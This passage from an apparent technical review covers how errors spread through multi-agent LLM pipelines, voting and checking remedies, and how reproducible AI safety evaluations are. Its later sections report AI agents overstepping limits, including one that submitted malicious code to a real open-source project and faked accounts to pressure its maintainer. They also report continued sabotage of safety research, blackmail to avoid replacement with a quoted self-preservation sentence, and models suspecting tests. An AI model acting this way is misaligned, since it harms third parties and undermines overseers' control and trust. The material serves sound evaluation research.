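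#### Reasoning models that have to read a wrong draft

Agents in a pipeline can't ignore earlier work as the Qwen3 models did, because their task requires them to read it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to a pipeline in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The incorrect solutions came from three of the open-weight models, on problems that these models solved only some of the time. The table averages accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

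| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Qwen3-32B lost about 16 points here, so reasoning doesn't protect a model once it has to engage with the mistake. Even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, open-weight models still did worse on most of the benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues examined why with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Every solution has a tree structure, so they could count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. Models wrote solutions that were structurally closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they worked without one.

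GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points. This is encouraging, but Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of these problems without help, and mistakes are easier to spot in problems a model can already solve.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) found much larger effects in commercial models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about geometric shapes after a conversation in which the model appeared to have answered the same question wrongly. Accuracy fell by 37% on average. It fell by 36% in programming, but the researchers had picked problems that each model had failed at its first attempt.

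Repeating the planted wrong answer reduced accuracy further. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the accuracy of three small open-weight models fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five. Nam and colleagues had chosen the wrong options at random, so the models had no inclination towards them. Yet after ten repetitions, the planted option made up at least 75% of each of seven models' wrong answers on a science test. With three wrong options, chance would give about 33%.

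In this experiment the model answers the same question again and again, so it can go wrong just by repeating itself. The running total is a better test of whether mistakes lead to new ones, because the right answer changes every turn. Depending on the task, a visible mistake reduced the accuracy of strong models from 2025 and early 2026 by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. None of the three groups tested models from the second half of 2026.

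### Adding up every path

A pipeline can amplify an error even if each of its agents damps it, because an agent may hear the same error from several others. Suppose each of three agents passes on 0.8 of any difference in what it reads. Agent 2 reads agent 1, and agent 3 reads both. If a difference of size 1 enters at agent 1, then:

- agent 1's output differs by 0.8
- agent 2's output differs by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
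- agent 3 reads a combined difference of 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, and its output differs by 0.8 × 1.44 ≈ 1.15

Adding up the routes from start to finish gives the same total. The direct route contributes 0.8² = 0.64, and the route through agent 2 contributes 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. If agent 3 read only agent 2, the total would be about 0.51. With both routes, the error grows overall if each agent passes on more than about 0.755 of the error it receives.

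*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) applies this idea to real agents with a method called REPA. The method runs each task with and without a planted error. A judge then compares the two versions of every agent's input and output, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 on factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the sources and relevance to the task.

They use many such pairs to estimate two matrices, or tables of numbers, for each agent. The input matrix describes how changes in earlier messages alter what the agent reads, and the response matrix, M, describes how changes in what it reads alter what it writes. Matrices can represent one kind of error turning into another, such as a wrong date in the input leading to an invented explanation in the output.

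For each link between two agents, multiplying the receiver's two matrices gives the share of a difference that the link passes on. A large matrix, W, collects all the links. Its square, W², covers all routes of two links, W³ all routes of three, and so on:

S = I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

I stands for an error that enters at an agent and takes no further link, and L is the number of links in the longest route. The sum ends there because messages only travel forward. If agents reply to one another over several rounds, each turn counts as a separate agent. The predicted change in the final answer is then:

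change in final answer = C × S × M × B × planted error

B marks where the error enters, and C picks out the final answer. In the three-agent example, the entry in S that connects agent 1 to agent 3 is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, and multiplying by M = 0.8 gives 1.15 again.

The method assumes that differences add up, but in text they don't always. For example, an agent that reads the same false date twice doesn't produce a date that is twice as wrong. The estimated input matrices can allow for some of this by giving repeated messages less weight, but they remain an approximation. The formula also predicts no difference between two runs when no perturbation is introduced, although such runs may well differ.

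#### One misled agent or all of them

Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequential pipeline, a debate and a mesh. They used questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts from several Wikipedia articles. They planted a factual error by changing a name, a relation, a date or a quantity.

When all the agents that read the shared material received the false version, accuracy averaged over the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

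The path sum suggests one reason for the gap. In the three-agent example, a difference of 0.2 produces a final difference of 0.23 if it enters only at agent 1, but 0.52 if all three agents receive it directly. Shared exposure also makes more of the input false from the start and leaves no agent with a correct copy for comparison. The experiment doesn't separate these reasons, so the gap doesn't measure only how strongly agents pass errors on.

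A single point of entry for errors is safe only if other agents have independent access to the facts. Singh and Pawar's false figures also entered at one point, but the later agents got all their information through it, and most of the figures survived. In the experiment that reworded a policy case for a committee, every agent read the new wording in every round, so the exposure was shared. A rounding difference usually starts in one agent's message, so a committee that withstands one of these changes may not withstand the other.

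Without planted errors, the largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, had the highest accuracy in every arrangement, but under shared exposure it still lost 21 to 33 percentage points in the multi-agent arrangements. The size of the loss also depended on the arrangement. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a pipeline with feedback.

#### How well the prediction works

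Yu and colleagues checked whether REPA could predict, on new questions, which combinations of arrangement, error type and entry point would change the final answer most. They compared it with simpler methods that predict the effect on the final answer directly from the planted error. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Method | Rank correlation with measured effect | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
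|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole arrangement | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One matrix for the whole arrangement | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

REPA is much better at ranking the cases but only slightly better at predicting how large each change will be. Results also varied by subject. Across ten sets of questions with the 14-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49. The photosynthesis questions had a good rank correlation of 0.82 but an average error of 0.39. A tester could use REPA to decide which agents to examine more closely, but shouldn't rely on it to predict how much damage a mistake will do.

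The comparison also favours REPA because the simpler methods use a single estimate for all entry points in an arrangement, so they can't distinguish an error that reaches one agent from one that reaches all of them. Since that difference has a large effect on accuracy, some of REPA's advantage probably comes from using the error's entry point rather than from adding up paths. A fairer comparison would give the simpler methods a separate estimate for each entry point.

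The same judge scored both the local changes and the final ones, so a consistent bias in its scoring could also have made them agree more closely. For these predictions, the judge also received a description of the planted error, with an instruction not to treat the description as evidence.

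## Ways to damp the differences, and what they cost

Designers can reduce the differences between runs by taking a vote among independent answers, restarting each step from a saved state, having a coordinator check the workers, or placing checks between stages. All of these take extra computation, and some make runs more consistent without making them more accurate.

### Voting on independent answers

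If an agent approves a refund request in 80% of runs and refuses it in 20%, two runs reach the same decision 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the operator instead runs the agent five times and takes the majority decision, the majority approves the refund 94% of the time, and two such majority decisions agree 89% of the time. Voting makes decisions more consistent whether or not approval is correct, as long as the runs are independent and one answer is clearly more common. If the agent is evenly split, two majority decisions agree only half the time, however many runs go into each.

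Voting also damps only what varies from voter to voter. Each voter has its own random draws, so a vote reduces sampling noise. But a rewording that makes every voter more likely to refuse shifts the whole vote towards refusal. Damping the effect of wording would require giving the voters differently worded versions of the case.

Generating five answers uses five times as many tokens as generating one, but adds little delay if the agents run in parallel. A vote also discards information, because a 3–2 result and a 5–0 result lead to the same decision. Operators should keep the count, since a narrow result means another vote might go the other way.

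### When voters share a mistake

The classic argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a large enough group will almost certainly reach the right majority decision. Correlated errors, such as those in a debate, weaken this argument because they make the group equivalent to a smaller number of independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten, according to *Odds Law* (2026). Adding voters therefore never removes all the variation. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if each voter is right with probability p and the average correlation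 is ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes levels off at p(1 − p)ρ.

*Odds Law* proves that a very large vote goes wrong on the cases where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on 90% of questions and a 30% chance on the rest. A single attempt is right 75% of the time overall. A very large vote is right on 90% of questions, and adding voters can't improve on that. On the hard questions, a single attempt is wrong 70% of the time and a vote of five is wrong 84% of the time. With more voters the mistake becomes almost certain, so repeated votes agree with each other more often than single attempts do, but on the wrong answer.

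Using different models helps only if they fail on different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of their answers. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so even a perfect selector could get at most 94.8% right.

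You can't calculate this ceiling from the correlations between pairs of models. For example, two groups of three models could each face four equally common types of question. In the first group, each model fails alone on one type, and all three fail on the fourth. In the second, each pair fails on one type, and no model fails on the fourth. In both groups, every model is wrong half the time and every pair fails together a quarter of the time. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first group and on none in the second. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a joint failure rate of 2.1%, less than half the measured rate. The measured rate is uncertain (3.0% to 8.1%) because it is based on only 17 problems.

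Choosing several of the best models may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Model Capability Dominates* found that prompting one model to use different strategies didn't solve the problem of shared errors when it was tested on competition mathematics.

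Selecting models for diversity helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. On the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, they fell by 4.3 per 100, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions unanswered and got 1.2 fewer right.

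An operator who fears wrong approvals more than wrong refusals might require four votes out of five instead of a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which uses votes from 28 models, shows that shared errors can change which threshold has the lowest expected loss. An operator who assumes the models err independently may therefore choose the wrong threshold.

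### Voting at every step and restarting from the result

A vote on the final result helps little in a long task if nearly every run contains a mistake somewhere. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had their agents vote on every step instead. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

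For each move, MAKER queries GPT-4.1-mini several times. Every call receives only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It passes only the winning move and position to the next step, so differences in how the calls reasoned or worded their answers don't carry over.

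Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes are for the same alternative, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then:

error per step = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. With p = 0.99, the formula gives:

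| Required lead, k | Error per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If k is the lead and p is the chance that a vote is correct, a step takes about k / (2p − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 for a lead of four.

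In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER got every move right. That fits the formula, because short answers from GPT-4.1-mini were wrong about once in 1,000 times, and at that rate a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of success.

The formula assumes that the votes at each step are independent and that all steps are equally hard, and neither was quite true. One step took 18 votes because some calls misread the position, treating the first disk listed on a peg as the top one when it was the bottom one. The right answer still won, but if most calls had misread the position, voting would have made things worse, and a single step like that can ruin a million-step run. When each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four produces it only 16% of the time.

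To reduce shared mistakes, MAKER discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both are signs of confusion. An earlier version of the program tried to repair badly formatted answers, which left more steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the prompt contained a correct strategy, right answers always matched exactly, and a short list described everything the next agent needed. A policy discussion has none of these features. In a smaller test, agents had to divide multiplication problems into parts themselves. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and reached the 95% target with six-digit numbers.

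Saved states can also help without a vote. If a check fails, the operator can return the agent to the last state that passed and let it try again. The check has to detect the mistake, and the saved state has to be right, or every new attempt starts from the same error. Restarting also can't undo actions outside the system, such as sending an email.

### A coordinator that checks the workers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of agent group. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks test web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. The table gives averages over all the tests.

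| Arrangement | How it works | Success rate | Turns per task | Error-amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator directs three workers and checks their results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
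| Hybrid | A coordinator directs workers that also exchange messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The independent agents didn't vote, so their poor results are no evidence against voting.

A factor of 17.2 seems to mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. That is impossible here, because the single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks, and a group that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues use three different measures of error:

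- The error-amplification factor in the table is a "trace-level" estimate. It measures how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the records of the runs.
- The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised ones.
- The change in the factual error rate is an increase of 4.6% for independent agents. The other three arrangements, in which agents check one another's work, reduced it by 22.7% on average.

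The figures of 17.2 and 4.6% don't contradict each other, because the first concerns extra work and the second factual errors. The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret. It is supposed to reflect coordination failures, yet Kim and colleagues report no such failures for independent agents, which never communicate. The factor by itself also didn't significantly predict success once they had allowed for other properties of the groups (p = 0.66). The factual error rates are better evidence that checking helps.

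How much a coordinator helps depends on the task. In financial analysis, where workers could study filings, news and operations separately, using a group with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft planning, where each action depends on the previous one, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. These results are about errors and don't show whether a coordinator makes repeated runs differ less.

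A centralised group took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, which causes delay. Its token use is less clear. Kim and colleagues state that every arrangement had the same total budget for reasoning, but they also state that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. The success rates were nearly equal, so the two statements can't both be true if they count the same tokens.

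A coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it divides a question differently in two runs, all the workers start the second run with different instructions than in the first. The coordinator's quality may still matter less than the workers' quality. In the web research test, strong workers under a weak coordinator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models.

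### How much a reviewer can catch

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives an upper limit on how much a group can multiply failures in an ideal case. Suppose a task has n independent subtasks, each fails with probability p, and a single failure spoils the whole result:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

A group of n agents therefore fails at most n times as often as one agent on one subtask. If a reviewer removes a share d of the errors, each subtask's chance of spoiling the result falls from p to p(1 − d), and the group fails at most n(1 − d) times as often. With three agents that each fail 10% of the time, the whole task fails 27.1% of the time without a reviewer and 14.3% of the time with one that removes half the errors.

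With three workers, the limit is three, which also suggests that the factor of 17.2 measures something else. Banu warns against using 17.2 and 4.4 to work out n or d. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every error. If the reviewer is based on the same model as the workers, it may miss the errors that the workers tend to make.

### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar ran the same number-matching program either after every handoff in their financial pipeline or only once at the end. With a check after every handoff, 16.2% of the planted errors remained, compared with 58.4% with one final check and 60.7% with none. Since the first check accounted for nearly all of the reduction, a designer who can include only one should put it after the first agent.

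Checking early explains only part of the gap. The checks between stages passed a correction to the next agent, but no agent came after the final check to revise the report. A final check that sent the report back for revision might do much better. The program also had reference figures to compare with, whereas a check in a real pipeline needs access to the original sources.

The checks made the reports less coherent. On a scale from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, the reports scored 3.93, compared with 4.44 for reports with only a final check. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, which left a gap. Only one intervention rejected a correct figure, so false alarms weren't the cause.

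Checks against a source make two runs more likely to state the same facts, but they don't affect differences of judgment, such as whether a cost increase deserves a warning.

### Stability without accuracy

A stable system can give the same wrong answer every time, but consistent agents are generally right more often. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs, accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where an agent's repeated runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where they followed four or more.

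This pattern did not hold on hard tasks. Of the 61 pairs of a model and a hard task in which the agent behaved consistently, automatic scoring marked 52 as wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently from the answer key. In the remaining 36 or so pairs, more than half of the 61, the agent consistently gave a wrong answer. Operators therefore can't treat agreement between runs as evidence of correctness, especially on difficult cases.

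To judge whether voting could help, we can divide a model's error into bias, which persists across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports the share of error that is variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that in the multiple-choice tests, this measure counts all of a question's error as variance whenever the most common answer is right, so a model that answers a question correctly 99 times out of 100 appears completely incoherent on it. This makes the measure a poor guide to how erratic a model is, but it does identify the errors that a large enough vote would remove.

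Some differences aren't worth removing. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical tasks and compared which tools the agents called, in what order and with what arguments. When the choice and order of tools were consistent, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% when they weren't. Variation in the arguments wasn't significantly related to success. Harder tasks may cause both inconsistent tool use and failure, so forcing an agent to use the same tools every time wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

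Reducing variation can also remove useful alternatives. In the Colombian law test, the vote gave the wrong answer to many questions that at least one model had answered correctly. Making all agents alike increases stability but removes disagreement that might have exposed a shared mistake.

The table lists the main sources of variation with the remedy that acts on each.

| Source of variation | Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost |
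|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding and server load | Deterministic serving | Hardware and software stay fixed | Slower output |
| Random sampling | Vote on independent answers | One answer is clearly more common | Tokens for every extra answer |
| Wording and order of options | Vote across several versions of the case | All versions have the same meaning | More runs and careful checking of the versions |
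| Speaking order and early answers | Separate answers before any discussion, then a vote | Agents can answer without one another's information | Fewer chances to correct one another |
| Old messages that agents keep rereading | Shorter memory or a restart from a saved state | The state contains everything that matters | Lost context |
| Occasional slips in a long task | Vote at every step | Steps are small, and right answers are more likely than wrong ones | Several calls per step |
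| One agent's factual mistake | Early check against the sources, or a coordinator | The checker can recognise and correct the mistake | Delay, gaps in the text, a single point of failure |
| Changing tool results | Recorded results or a frozen copy of the data | The agent makes the same calls or uses only the copied data | Out-of-date information |
| A tendency to err that all agents share | Different models or outside evidence | The new source doesn't share the tendency | Less uniform answers and more work to compare them |

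## Testing whether a safety evaluation would come out the same again

Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times in a simulated office and approves it for release if it never misbehaves. If the agent misbehaves in 1% of such runs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the company approves it. A second company that repeats the test would reach the same verdict only 54% of the time (0.366² + 0.634²), even if both follow the procedure perfectly.

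### What has to repeat

A safety evaluation can be reproducible in its transcript, its rate or its conclusion. The transcript is reproducible if an exact replay gives the same transcript again. The rate is reproducible if new runs under the same conditions show the behaviour about as often, even if the transcripts differ. The conclusion is reproducible if it stays the same under another wording, scaffold or judge. *Stochastic CHAOS* makes a similar distinction between bitwise determinism, distributional reproducibility and semantic stability.

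A safety evaluation can find the same rate of harmful compliance across runs even if every transcript differs. For example, if an agent complies with 5% of harmful requests however people word them, a tester can rely on that figure.

### Refusals that change with the seed

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds.

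| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 12.6 | 19.4 |

The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, so the flips at temperature 0 must have other causes. Larsen ran vLLM without its deterministic mode, and Qwen2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of requests. The judge caused at least nine of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, because it gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 requests for which the model's five answers were identical.

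A flip rate also depends on how many times the tester repeats each request. A model that complies with a certain request 5% of the time has a 23% chance of giving mixed results in five attempts and a 64% chance in 20. This is one reason the rates rise to between 18% and 28% when Larsen pools all 20 responses to each request. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of runs per request.

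The overall refusal rate is much steadier than the individual decisions, so two testers would report nearly the same rate but different lists of failures. For Llama at temperature 1, at most 23.6% of requests received both refusals and other answers. If p is the chance that the model refuses a given request, the average of p(1 − p) is at most about 0.063, by the calculation used earlier for repeated agent runs. If the requests vary independently, the refusal rate over all 876 then has a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 percentage points between seeds.

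Changing the judge moved the average more than that. Of the same 35,005 responses from Llama and Qwen2.5, one judge rated 5.6% as fully compliant and another rated 8.3% that way.

Larsen also calculated how often a single response matches the majority label of five responses to the same request, though only for Llama 3.1 8B. They matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat inflated because the single response is one of the five. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time, a response drawn from a typical 3–2 split matches the majority 60% of the time, but two new responses agree only 52% of the time.

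Larsen recommends one response per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and at least five at higher ones to get more than 97% agreement. This advice suits a tester who wants the right label for every request, but a tester who wants the overall rate usually learns more from new requests than from more responses to the same ones.

Repeated attempts also matter because a malicious user can ask again. In 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For half of those pairs, a user would need no more than about two attempts on average. That probably overstates the danger, since a request that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would rarely be included in this group.

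The models in this experiment were small and answered single requests without tools. An agent in a simulated workplace makes many more choices, and the tester also has to invent the workplace.

### Small changes to an agent's scenario

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measured which details of a scenario affect misbehaviour. They placed 23 models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 11 environments where an agent could do something its users wouldn't approve of. In one, the agent sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the agent.

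The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios at random and independently of one another, and collected 628,653 samples. They then fitted this model:

log(odds of misbehaviour) = baseline + effect of feature 1 + … + effect of feature 12

The odds are the probability of misbehaviour divided by the probability of no misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to about 50%. The odds ratio is therefore much larger for a rise from 1% to 5% than for a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

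The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, telling it to avoid misaligned behaviour, and telling it how independently to act. An agent ought to respond to different instructions, so these changes are not perturbations, and features that shouldn't matter are a better test of stability. Renaming the tags around the agent's reasoning made very little difference. Irrelevant filler in the scenario increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly affected Google's. Adding everyday emails to make a scenario more realistic could therefore change how the companies' models compare.

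Before taking measurements, the researchers revised their environments until some misbehaviour appeared, because the first versions typically produced none. Testers who do this can mistake luck for an effect. Suppose someone tries 50 wordings of a scenario, runs each 20 times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. Even if the true rate is 2% for every wording, the chosen one will have shown a rate of 10% or more about 95% of the time. If the tester then removes a threat from the scenario and the rate falls to 2%, the threat will appear to have caused the misbehaviour, even though the rate would have fallen anyway.

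*Propensity Inference* calls this circular analysis. To limit it, the researchers tested each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, instead of the combination most likely to produce misbehaviour. A simpler precaution is to choose the scenario with one set of runs and measure the rate of misbehaviour with another. Neither precaution makes the scenarios typical of ordinary use, because researchers still selected them for producing misbehaviour.

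### Turning one incident into a rate

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of agents with live internet access. In ten of 122 runs, an agent acted outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses.

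If the 43 runs were comparable, nine cases give a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. One attack in 43 runs gives a rate of 2%, with an interval from 0.1% to 12%. That one attack proves that the attack can happen, but how often it happens remains very uncertain.

#### Replaying the moment before the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from the middle. When an agent's context fills up, the program that runs it can replace the old messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words, such as "persona" for real people, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the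 agent continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the tool results, so the agent could do no harm.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. If the runs are independent, the first result implies that the model would continue the attack at least 86% of the time with this summary, and the second is compatible with anything from about 3% to 31%. The instruction clearly helped, but 25 runs are too few to show how large the remaining risk is.

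These are rates for an agent that is already on the verge of attacking. To get the rate for a whole run, a tester has to multiply by the chance of reaching that point:

rate per run = chance of reaching the point × chance of continuing from there

If one run in 43 reaches the point where the replay starts, and every such run continues, the rate per run is about 2%. The replay gives a good estimate of how often runs continue from that point, but it does not measure how often they reach it.

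#### A hundred new scenarios

To test whether the behaviour went beyond this one case, Järviniemi and colleagues also generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
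| Mythos 5 | 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 3 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5's attack was therefore not a fluke. The ranking at the bottom of the table is much less certain, because 0.3% is one run in 300 and 1% is about five in 500.

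Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered malicious code in the new scenarios, but all three often continued the attack in the replay from the edited summary. In the replay, an attack is already in progress, and preparing for an attack counts as well as carrying one out. GPT-5.5 also held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, rather than because it considered the attack wrong, so its rate might rise above zero in a scenario where the attack is easier.

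UK AISI found a similar contrast in a different test. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, never started sabotaging safety research on its own, but when it was given a run in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

The conditions of the test affected the results in other ways:

- Opus 4.8 filled its context before the planned end of the test in 153 of 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher than 8%.
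- GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on a real network.
- The newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5 did, which may account for some of their improvement.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether models attack even when they recognise the harm, and one of their conclusions depended on how they worded the question. Six of seven models often said yes when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, and attacked anyway. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

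#### Choosing what to divide by

A company can also search its records for similar events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found those three and a fourth, which the company had identified in the meantime, but nothing else as severe.

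There was one case per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the second. The rates differ almost entirely because Anthropic included far more transcripts in the second search, many of them from evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking. A useful rate counts only runs in which the agent had an opportunity to misbehave. The wider search is still valuable because it reduces the chance that Anthropic overlooked other serious cases.

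### What a restart can show about causes

Testers often read a transcript to find out why an agent misbehaved. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single transcript isn't enough. They studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. For each of four open-weight models, they took 20 records of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from every sentence.

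Sentences in which the model formed a plan had more influence on blackmail than sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The self-preservation sentences disappeared after a few resamples, and blackmail was almost as likely without them. Someone who read only one transcript would probably have blamed them, because they looked like an obvious motive.

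Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from another transcript changed the outcome very little. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The models tended to ignore or overwrite text that didn't fit their reasoning.

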